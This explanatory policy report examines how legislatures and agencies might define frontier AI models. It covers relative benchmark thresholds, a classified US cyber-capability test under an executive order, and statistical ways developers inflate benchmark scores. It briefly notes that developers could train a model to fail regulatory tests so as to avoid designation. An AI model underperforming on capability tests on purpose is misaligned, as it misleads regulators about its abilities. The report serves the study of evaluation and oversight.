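GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902. Its composite score is therefore 1.91 + 1.44 + 1.09 + 1.79 − 5.25, or 0.98. (Hobbhahn and colleagues report 0.99, because they used unrounded weights.)

In their example, Hobbhahn and colleagues arbitrarily chose GPT-4o as the reference model, so any model with at least its composite score would count as having high-impact capabilities. Nine of the 33 models qualified, including GPT-4o itself. If they had chosen o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two would have qualified. The choice of reference model affects how many models qualify far more than the details of the formula do, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that choice to the enforcement authority. They also propose exempting weak models from most of the testing. In their illustration, a model that scores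 below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests.

They tested the ranking's stability by adding random errors to the benchmark scores, typically of about five percentage points. The agreement they report between the old and new rankings means that about 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. They consider this stable enough for practical purposes, and it probably is for a general ranking. But for a legal threshold, the ranking of the few models closest to it matters most. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, came just below GPT-4o with a composite score of 0.94. Another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would have brought it level with GPT-4o.

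A faulty test can distort a ranking much more than small random errors can. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came 31st out of 33, although DeepSeek-V3, the model it was developed from, came fifth. R1 repeatedly used up the text allowed for each question before it gave an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out this failure and call their exercise a proof of concept. A regulator would surely notice such an absurd result, but might miss a fault in the harness that lowered a model's score by only a few points.

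Developers who want to avoid regulation also have a reason to score badly. They could train a model to fail the chosen tests, or run the tests carelessly. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the regulator prescribe the testing procedure in detail, and use its own result if it gets a substantially better score with the same method. They also expect companies to worry about their reputations, since customers look at the same benchmarks. That should deter a company that competes for customers on how capable its model is, but do little to deter one that plans to use its model only internally.

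This method needs a result for every model on every benchmark, and Hobbhahn and colleagues had to estimate a few missing ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, can work with many gaps. It adapts a statistical technique from educational testing, where examiners often need to compare pupils who sat different papers. For each model and benchmark, it assumes:

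expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. None of these values is known at the start, so a computer program searches for the values that best fit all the available results at once. If model A has scores on the first and second benchmarks and model B has scores on the second and third, the shared benchmark makes it possible to compare them.

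Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2. The formula predicts a score of 50 per cent for a model with a capability of 150, 73 per cent for one at 155 and 88 per cent for one at 160. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 120 and the same steepness, all three would score above 99 per cent, so it is saturated and can't separate them. Epoch can add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale, as long as some models have taken both the old and the new ones.

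The scale has no natural unit, so a score of 150 does not mean 150 per cent of anything. A model's score can also change after release, even if the model does not, because a new result may alter the estimated difficulty of a benchmark and so the scores of all the models tested on it. This can shift a model's score by up to one point.

### The Forum's rule on 4 December 2026

The Forum does not say which index to use, but the Epoch index can illustrate the Forum's rule. On 4 December 2026, the best model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with a score of 153.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 therefore counts as a frontier model with 153.8, while its GPT-5 Pro, with 150.5, does not.

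| Model | Index score | Release | Status on 4 December 2026 | Status on 11 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 153.8 | 11 December 2025 | Frontier | Frontier, and sets the threshold |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.4 | 18 November 2025 | Frontier, and sets the threshold | Not frontier |
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.5 | August 2025 | Not frontier | Not frontier |

GPT-5.2 qualifies by only 0.4 points. On the imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 150, that is roughly the difference between scoring 50 and 52 per cent. If re-estimation raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by half a point and left GPT-5.2's unchanged, GPT-5.2 would no longer qualify. GPT-5 Pro trails by 2.9 points, so it would stay below the threshold even if its score rose by a point and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by one.

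A week later, on 11 December, GPT-5.2 completes its first year, and other models then have to beat 153.8. Gemini 3 Pro leaves the class that day, although Google has not changed it. It qualified until then because the Forum compares each model with all *other* models of sufficient age, so the best of the older models still qualifies. A third company's model with a score of 153.6 would also drop out on 11 December. The threshold had already risen to 153.4 on 18 November, when Gemini 3 Pro completed its first year.

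A legislature could make the rule more stable by fixing a model's status on the day of its release. GPT-5.2 would then have been compared only with models from 2024 or earlier, and would have passed easily. The close cases would be new models that barely improved on year-old ones, and these new models are likely to come from developers well behind the leaders. Requiring a lead of at least one point would help less. It would guard against including a model by mistake, but the status of a model that led by about a point would be as doubtful as GPT-5.2's is now.

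### Objections to a relative threshold

A model's rank does not measure how dangerous it is. If all the leading models were harmless, the rule would still cover the best of them, and it would stop covering a dangerous model once better ones outranked it. *Frontier AI Auditing* relies instead on the other reason for the category, that people understand the newest systems least. That is a good reason to make developers test their newest models, but it doesn't justify letting them remove the safeguards from an older one that is still dangerous.

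Most developers' safety frameworks instead use absolute thresholds for particular capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). One such threshold is the ability to give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. These thresholds don't change when better models appear.

A comparison can still provide evidence about danger if someone has examined the reference model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* explains that if a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an earlier model that developers judged safe to release, they can infer that the new one is acceptable too. To assess danger more directly, testers can ask novices to carry out a simulated part of an attack, with and without a model's help, and measure the difference. The Forum's definition of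 a frontier model is not based on any such assessment, since it uses Gemini 3 Pro as the threshold only for its age and score. Even a comparison with a well-chosen reference model can mislead when the new model has a different kind of ability. For instance, a model that can guide laboratory work through images may need a thorough assessment even if its general scores are unremarkable.

*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that very few systems would be in scope if progress slowed, and that a burst of progress would bring in many more. If the best score rises by ten points in a year, every model within ten points of the best qualifies, but if it rises by one point, only models within one point do.

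The concession may go too far, because followers tend to catch up when the leaders slow down. Suppose five companies reach the same level and none gets beyond it. All five models qualify under the auditing definition, since they are "no more than a year behind" the best. Under the Forum's definition, none qualifies once the models are a year old, since none outperforms all the others. The EU's phrase "match or exceed" avoids this problem. A smaller class would also do little harm if the law were meant to examine unfamiliar abilities, since fewer would be appearing.

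Specialised models are harder to accommodate, because a model trained mainly on biological data might do poorly on general benchmarks and still be dangerous. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that its definition leaves out such models, and suggests adding separate thresholds for particular risks. A model that met any one of them would count as frontier-class. The Forum's definition lets a general-purpose model qualify through high-risk capability assessments, but it too leaves out models that are not general-purpose.

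Hobbhahn and colleagues' general measure accounted for 69 per cent of the variation among the models on the four benchmarks. The rest came from differences in the models' particular strengths, which a single score can hide. None of the four benchmarks tested dangerous skills specifically. Maldonado's proposal deals with such skills more directly, by basing the definition on the capabilities relevant to the risks that the law addresses. This would look more like a set of specialised tests than a general ranking.

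The last objection is that developers can't tell in advance whether the rule will apply to them, because they get test scores only after training. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge that it is still hard to predict a model's abilities from the scale of its training. The threshold also depends on what competitors release.

Under the Forum's rule, competitors' releases matter less than they seem to. Any model that has been in wide use for twelve months by December 2027 must already be on the market in December 2026. A company that plans a summer release can therefore look up the score it will have to beat, apart from small changes through re-estimation, but it doesn't know how well its own model will do. A company that aims for the lead can assume that the law will cover it, so this uncertainty mainly affects companies that expect to land near the threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* mentions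 that knowledgeable regulators could grant quick exemptions in such cases. Compute thresholds still have an advantage for duties that apply during training.

### Who can change the definition

A relative threshold could move automatically if the statute contained the formula and named an index. But if a US statute named the Epoch index, a private organisation could change whether GPT-5.2 came under the law by re-estimating the index. A legislature may prefer to have a public body choose the benchmarks and the reference model, but it would need to give that body the legal power to do so.

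In the United States, Congress can write the definition into a statute or let an agency issue it as a regulation. Statutes are harder to pass and amend, but they have more democratic legitimacy and withstand some legal challenges that could defeat a regulation. Agencies usually have more technical expertise and can act faster, but they normally have to publish a proposal, invite and respond to comments, publish the final rule, and then wait at least 30 to 60 days before it takes effect. According to *Legal Considerations*, the process takes several months to several years up to publication of the final rule. For economically important rules, a White House review typically adds several months.

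Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, but federal rulemaking could rarely move that fast. Agencies can skip some of the steps for "good cause". In October 2023 the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule against selling certain advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also set a deadline or shorten the comment period by statute, which would support regular updates more reliably than repeated claims of urgency.

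In 2024, agencies also lost some of their freedom to interpret statutes. Under the Chevron deference doctrine, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, and an agency's view counts only as far as it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". In 2010 the department defined these as motors of 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. The court ruled for the department because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's definition reasonable. Today a court would probably choose whichever definition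 better fitted the statute.

The same could happen to a statute that regulated "the most advanced" AI models without specifying who decides which models qualify. An agency might choose a lag of twelve months, a developer might argue for three, and a judge would have to pick the better reading. Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent that courts would "play a commanding role" in questions about AI. *Legal Considerations* argues that she somewhat overstated the effect, because Congress can still explicitly authorise an agency to define a term.

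If that authorisation only lets an agency update a compute figure, the agency may not be able to switch to benchmarks when compute stops working as a proxy. But a very broad authorisation might violate the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide its decisions. This test is currently easy to pass, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. However, some commentators expect the Court to tighten it. The major questions doctrine, which the Court first named in 2022, also limits how much rulemaking power Congress can give agencies.

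Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to develop a capability-based definition and update it regularly. To be safe from such challenges, the statute would have to make the Center's definition binding or name an agency that can. It would also have to explain which risks the definition should track.

The European Commission already has such powers. Under Article 51 it must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, when the thresholds no longer reflect the state of the art. It can change the compute figure and add benchmarks. Under Article 52 it can also revise the Annex XIII criteria. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the period. The Commission can't rewrite the basic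 definition in Article 3(64), but that definition is relative, so it needs less updating. As of 27 July 2026, almost two years after the Act entered into force, the compute figure was still 10²⁵.

California's SB 53 gives the state's administration less power. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes in its annual reviews, the first of which is due by 1 January 2027. The threshold stays at 10²⁶ unless the legislature passes a bill to change it.

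## A classified government test of cyber capability

Executive Order 14409 directs the US government to run its own tests of whether AI models can do things like break into a hospital network. A model's rank and the amount of computing used to train it don't show whether it has that kind of ability.

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an exceptional ability to find security flaws. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a preview version had identified thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers. Attackers and defenders can both use such a model, so the order tries to give the government and selected defenders a head start.

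### What the order provides

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order as published in the Federal Register, gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War (the order's term for Defense) and Homeland Security 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, acts for the Secretary of War, and the head of CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency, acts for the Secretary of Homeland Security. The three departments must also determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

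The order then gives the NSA Director the power to make "such a determination", after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to the threshold or to the decision about a particular model. IAPS, a think tank, takes it to mean that the Director decides which models are covered, while Tom's Hardware reports that the NSA will set the threshold. If the phrase refers only to the threshold, the order does not say which official decides about each model.

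The programme also includes a voluntary framework for developers. A company can ask the government whether a model qualifies, give the government access to a qualifying model, and work with it to choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early. These could include banks and power companies. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the other partners receive the model. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days.

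The order does not specify how long the partners should have the model before the public gets it, or what happens if the government finds something alarming. It requires protection for the developer's secrets and states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer that disagrees with a decision cannot sue under it.

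The designation also has a defensive use. Under another section, the Department of Homeland Security is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

The test measures only cyber capability, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. In this respect the category is much narrower than the ones in California and the EU, and narrower than the one in President Biden's 2023 order, which had a separate compute threshold for biological models.

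### The case for a secret test

Unlike a compute threshold, a cyber test measures a dangerous ability directly, so it can identify a small distilled model that is good at hacking and leave out an enormous one that isn't. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the order a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's, because it provides for a government benchmark for measuring when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress could later attach compulsory duties to the same benchmark.

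If the government published the test's tasks, a developer could train its model on them to raise its score, or train it to fail them and so avoid the designation. Keeping the tasks secret makes both much harder, although a developer can still guess what kind of tasks the test contains and train on similar ones.

Foreign governments and criminals could also read a published test. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, strongly criticises the order but accepts that classification prevents adversaries from working out which exploits (methods of attack that take advantage of a flaw) the government can and cannot detect. Some of the most realistic test material may also be unrepaired flaws, and publishing those would help attackers immediately.

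The agencies can also revise the test quickly, since the order does not require them to invite public comment first. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross defended this flexibility at a cybersecurity conference in Las Vegas in August. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report, quotes him as saying that a regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours" after it was approved. He was exaggerating, but the EU has kept the same compute threshold through two years of rapid progress, and a federal regulation can take more than two years to write.

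All these advantages depend on the quality of the test, and if a secret test is badly made, people outside the government may not notice. The order doesn't specify how the agencies should choose the tasks, which tools a model should have, or how hard the testers should try to get its best performance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the resources for building the benchmark and the roles of the organisations involved are also unclear.

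### What developers can find out

Developers may learn something about the test, because the order tells the agencies to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase it does not define. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the agencies may share the threshold itself on the same terms. A company would learn little about the test if the agencies told it only that its model is covered. Separate scores for finding flaws, writing exploits and moving through a network would show it which skills to work on. Hickok expects participating companies to learn how their own models score, though employees without a security clearance may not.

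Developers can also ask whether models "under development" qualify. This partly solves the problem that capability tests usually produce a result only when a model is finished. According to Axios, companies want to know early whether the framework is likely to apply, and an early answer would let them plan for the 30-day review.

But a company saves many versions of a model during training, and the order doesn't limit how many it can submit. If a March version does not qualify and an April version does, the company knows that something it did in between took the model over the threshold. It learns a little more about the test from each result, even if the tasks stay secret.

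A company could use this information to stay just below the threshold and avoid a delay. Or it might want to qualify so that it could advertise that its model had completed a government security review. The agencies can protect the test by limiting the number of requests or by using new tasks each time. The framework is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the agencies do this.

### The framework of August 2026

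A White House official said the administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline (Semafor, *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). On 4 August the White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The companies agreed to the arrangement, and the administration did not plan to publish the framework (Fortune, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*), so the public did not learn which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. A week later the White House had still not explained when testing would begin (Campus Technology, 2026, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*).

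Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that officials at the meeting had exempted open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, including those from Chinese developers. If the report is correct, the framework leaves out some very capable models. In July the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, one of a series of Chinese open models that Bloomberg described as rivalling the best American ones.

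The exemption makes some sense in a programme based on early access. A Chinese company would be unlikely to give the NSA an unreleased model, and once the weights are public, the government can download and test the model without anyone's permission. By then, however, attackers have it too, and nobody can recall it. The exemption makes less sense for an American company that plans to publish its weights, because early access to the model could give defenders a useful head start.

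The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), and no report of its release seems to have appeared by early December. On 3 December, the White House gave details of a separate programme. The six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the administration in September have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

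### Pressure to take part

If participation is really voluntary, a secret threshold does limited harm, because a company that dislikes the terms can decline. The administration could hardly have made the programme compulsory by this order alone. Just Security, a legal publication, explains that doing so would have required an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

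Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies have little real choice. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI released its new model GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to do so. OpenAI released the model more widely after the administration gave approval in July. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written from a different part of the political spectrum, reaches a similar conclusion about the order.

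These events show that the government can delay a release without a licensing law. Both happened before August, and the action against Anthropic relied on export controls, which are a separate power, so neither shows how the finished framework works. The Center itself accepts that the action may have been legitimate. But after what happened in June, a company may treat a request under the framework as an instruction. The secret threshold would then work much like a legal one, except that companies would have no published rule to consult and no right of appeal under the order.

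The Congressional Research Service points out that if major developers decline to take part, the programme will miss their models, however good the test is. A company has the most reason to decline when it expects a bad result, and the order provides no penalty for refusing.

### Objections to the secrecy

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. If the testers used a faulty harness and a dangerous model scored too low, the error might go unnoticed until someone misused the model. The objection assumes that the Director's "determination" covers individual models. On the narrower reading, the NSA would still help build the test and choose the threshold without an outside check.

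Hickok focuses on public accountability. The order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress, and it gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Researchers and journalists cannot find out how the NSA chose the threshold or whether the agency applies it consistently.

The government's civilian testing body has also become less open. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a June report in the Wall Street Journal, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. A letter published by the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the matter with the White House. By November the Center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had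 also stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

Large companies may also gain an advantage. *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its conversations about the framework. Those developers have to decide, without having read the terms, whether to submit a model. Most of their models are probably far below the threshold, so they lose little. The exception is a small company that has cheaply built a model with strong hacking abilities. A capability test should be especially good at finding such a model, but the company may know the least about how to submit it.

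In September, 28 organisations asked the White House to release the framework (Rocco, *More Than Two Dozen Organizations Urge White House to Make AI Framework*). In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they call for a transparent process. The signatories came from both left and right (Gold, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, 2026). The libertarian Cato Institute had already published a criticism, Londoño's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026). Londoño had warned in June that the government could use its influence over early access against companies in conflict with the administration.

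In the administration's brief public defence, a White House official told Axios that officials did not have to "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. Cairncross's argument for flexibility is more substantial, but the government could keep the document both flexible and public by publishing each new version. The security argument is strong for the test tasks and probably for detailed scores, but much weaker for the framework, which the order does not classify. An adversary would gain little from learning how long a review may last, how a hospital becomes a trusted partner or whether open-weight models are exempt.

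De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a compromise modeled on export controls. For decades, the US government has published the technical limits in its export rules, such as encryption key length in bits, so that companies can work out their obligations, but has kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants it to publish the kinds of cyber capability that lead to a review, and perhaps a screen based on compute or capability.

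Hacking ability is harder to express as a number than encryption key length, which an engineer can read from a product's design. A published threshold of 60 per cent would not help a developer that could not take the test. A description in words would be more useful. For example, the government could announce that it reviews any model able to take over an up-to-date operating system without human help. Developers could then run their own experiments, and the government would not have to reveal any of its test tasks. A public compute figure could serve as an early warning, as long as the NSA could still designate models below it.

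De Mooy also asks for written reasons, an appeal to another authority, and yearly statistics on the number, length and outcome of reviews. If the time limit expired, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. These measures would not require officials to publish the test.

### Independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the test classified but bringing in outside experts. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies that run the test.

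An assessor would act as an intermediary between the developer and the agencies, which would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this with FedRAMP, the government's security approval programme for cloud services. An extra assessor adds time and expense, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already work under Defense Department contracts. It also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for trusted partners.

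The centres' agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a model qualifies. But they do depend on the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The centres could catch technical errors, such as a broken harness or a careless attempt at elicitation, but they might hesitate to challenge a decision that senior officials strongly wanted. Under the proposal, the public would also not learn the results unless the government agreed to publish a summary.

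### A statutory definition of "Super Intelligence"

Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It also gave the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology 60 days, until 28 November, to send the President a proposed statutory definition of the term. The proposal must assess whether this definition should modify, expand or replace the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The law firm notes that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public, and that only Congress can change the statutory definition.

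No proposed definition seems to have become public by early December. Until one takes effect, the new term covers the same systems as the old one, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* explains. Many of those systems are far less capable than any frontier model. Senator Sanders and Representative Casar propose a ban on "superintelligence", which is almost the same word but refers to a much narrower category.

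## How training for a test separates the score from the ability

The European experts' composite score, the Frontier Model Forum's comparison with year-old models and the NSA's classified test all rely on test scores as evidence of what a model can do. That evidence is good only if the developer has not tailored the model to the test.

### A test as a sample

A law might cover any model that finds the flaw in at least 60 per cent of the benchmark's 200 programs with known security flaws. But the legislature wants to know what share of flaws the model would find in all the software an attacker might target. This share, p, is the model's true ability. The score estimates p much as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates an election result.

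*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for such an estimate to be sound. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The items must be drawn at random from a single population, and there must be enough of them. Benchmarks usually fit the second condition poorly from the start, because their makers use the flaws they can find rather than a random sample from all software.

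How many items are enough depends on the precision required. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an infinite, unseen "super-population" of questions. If the model gets each of n questions either right or wrong, the standard error of the score (the typical gap between score and ability that comes from luck) is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

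For a model with a true ability of 55 per cent, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. About 95 per cent of its scores will fall within 1.96 standard errors of its true ability, or between 48 and 62 per cent. The law should not cover this model, but it has about a 9 per cent chance of reaching the 60 per cent threshold by luck.

The formula assumes that the questions are unrelated, but test questions are often related. Miller, who works at Anthropic, examined a reading test called DROP, which has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of its questions wrong, and once Miller allowed for this, the standard error was three times as large. Suppose our 200 programs came from 50 companies, four from each, and the model always found either all four flaws or none. The test would then provide only 50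 independent results, and the standard error would double to 7 points.

Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same model can get different scores on the same questions. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for analysing test results, the scores from two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

Random errors are about as likely to lower a score as to raise it, and a longer test reduces their effect. Training for the test, however, biases the score upward, and lengthening the test may not reduce that bias at all.

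### Leaked answers

Benchmark questions circulate on websites, in research papers and in collections of code, and developers gather training data from all of these. The result can be contamination. If a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and answers the rest with its true ability p, then:

score = c + (1 − c)p

If a model has a true ability of 55 per cent and 15 per cent of the answers have leaked to it, its expected score is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.55, or about 62 per cent. The law then covers a model that it should have left out. Even 23 leaked programs out of 200 would have raised the expected score above the 60 per cent threshold.

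The formula assumes perfect memory and leaked questions of average difficulty. The model's score stays at 55 per cent if it would have found all 30 of the leaked flaws anyway, and rises to 70 per cent if it would have missed them all. An auditor who knows only how many questions leaked therefore can't tell exactly how much the leak raised the score.

A longer test with the same share of leaked answers would make the tester more confident in the wrong figure. With 20,000 programs, the standard error shrinks to about a third of a percentage point, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 61.1 to 62.4 per cent.

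Developers can search their training data for test questions, but a simple search misses a lot. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, reviews how test material gets through. A search for identical text won't find paraphrased questions, and some training datasets are derived from a benchmark without containing exact copies of it. Training and test examples can also share a source. If two programs contain the same faulty piece of borrowed code, a model trained on one has seen the flaw in the other, even though the programs have different names and do different things.

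Developers can search more carefully when the training set is small. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), a paper on models that operate a computer by typed commands, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million possible pairs. The researchers looked first for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks with the same meaning in different words. A pre-training dataset of several trillion tokens is far larger, and a developer that buys data or starts from someone else's model may not have the text to search.

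### Choosing the best of many variants

Developers usually train several variants of a model, with slightly different data or settings, and keep the one that scores best. Suppose a company trains 20 variants that all have a true ability of 55 per cent, and that luck affects each score independently. On average, the highest score will be about 1.9 standard errors, or 6.6 points, above the true ability. The company will therefore report about 62 per cent, even though no variant is better than the others and no question has leaked. The probability that at least one variant reaches 60 per cent is about 84 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for a single variant.

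If the company tested the winner on 200 new programs, its expected score would be 55 per cent again. The winner's first score was inflated because the company used the same test to choose the variant and to measure it.

Variants of one model are rarely independent, however. They learn from similar data, so questions that happen to suit one will probably suit the rest, and choosing the best one raises the score less. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 systems that label photographs on the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two systems were both right or both wrong on 85 per cent of the images, compared with 62 per cent if their mistakes had been independent. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6, which would reduce the gain from choosing the best of 20 variants from 6.6 points to 4.2. Variants from a single company are probably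 even more alike.

The table gives the expected gain for a true ability of 55 per cent.

| Variants tested | 200 questions, independent variants | 200 questions, correlation of 0.6 | 2,000 questions, independent variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 points | 1.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 20 | 6.6 points | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 8.8 points | 5.6 points | 2.8 points |

Unlike contamination, selecting the best-scoring variant of a model inflates the score less on a longer test. The inflation also grows slowly with the number of variants, so a company that can afford only a few still gets most of it.

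*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) objected to this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by letting users choose between two anonymous answers. The site allowed a few companies to test many variants in private and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They recommend that the site publish every result and limit each company to, for example, three private variants at a time. On our 200-question test, a limit of three would cut the gain by more than half, but a company could still test three more variants the following month.

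A company can gain much more if it uses each result to design the next attempt. Suppose the 200 questions have yes-or-no answers. A developer with no knowledge of the subject submits 20 sets of random answers and learns each score. It reverses every set that scored below 50 per cent, so all 20 are now slightly better than chance on this test. For each question, it then picks the most common answer among the 20 sets. These answers will score about 60 per cent, right at the legal threshold, and with 100 sets they will score about 71 per cent. On new questions, the same method would score 50 per cent.

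According to Mania and colleagues, the possible error from testing k models on n questions grows roughly as √(log k ÷ n) if the models are chosen in advance, but can grow to about √(k ÷ n) if models are combined according to their results. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that the usual statistical guarantees no longer give a useful limit on the error once the number of successive attempts reaches the number of test questions. A developer with an automated system could quickly make 200 attempts on our test.

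The danger depends on how much the tester reveals. If the tester in the example had said only whether each set of answers reached 60 per cent, the reply would nearly always have been no, and the developer would have learned almost nothing. A developer whose model was already close to 60 per cent would learn more from the same reply. Separate scores for several skills reveal even more. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that when users can weight the parts of a benchmark differently, many more submissions can come first in some ranking, so developers get useful feedback more often.

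### Practising the kind of question

A developer can also raise a score without seeing any test questions. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) introduced the term "training on the test task" for using knowledge of a test during training. A developer might add thousands of exam-style questions to the training data, or rewrite ordinary web pages as questions and answers. It might also try several mixtures of training data and keep the one with the best benchmark results, which favors material that raises the score even if nobody writes practice questions.

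The effect on our test depends on how narrow the test is. Suppose all 200 programs are web applications, and web applications make up a tenth of the software the legislature is worried about. The developer trains the model on thousands of other web applications, and the model's score rises from 55 to 70 per cent. If the model learns nothing that helps with other kinds of software, its ability across the whole class rises only a tenth as much, from 55 to 56.5 per cent. A search for leaked questions would find nothing, and a longer test of web applications would be just as misleading.

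Some of what a model learns from practice may be unrelated to the subject being tested. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, gives four possible answers to each question. Small models often have trouble with this format and tend to pick answer A. A model that has practised multiple-choice questions avoids such mistakes and scores higher without knowing any more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues attribute most of newer models' 7-point lead over older ones on MMLU to this kind of practice.

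Developers can also train models for leaderboards that rely on human judges. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical paper about AI, concludes that leaderboards like Chatbot Arena measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, not how the model performs in long tasks with real consequences. A developer can train a model to be more persuasive, and it will climb the ranking even if its answers are no more accurate.

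### Adjusting the harness

The developer can also change the harness without changing the model. It might rewrite the instructions, add a code search tool, allow more time or let the model check its own work. If the developer tries 20 harnesses on the test and reports the best result, the arithmetic of selection applies to harnesses as it did to variants.

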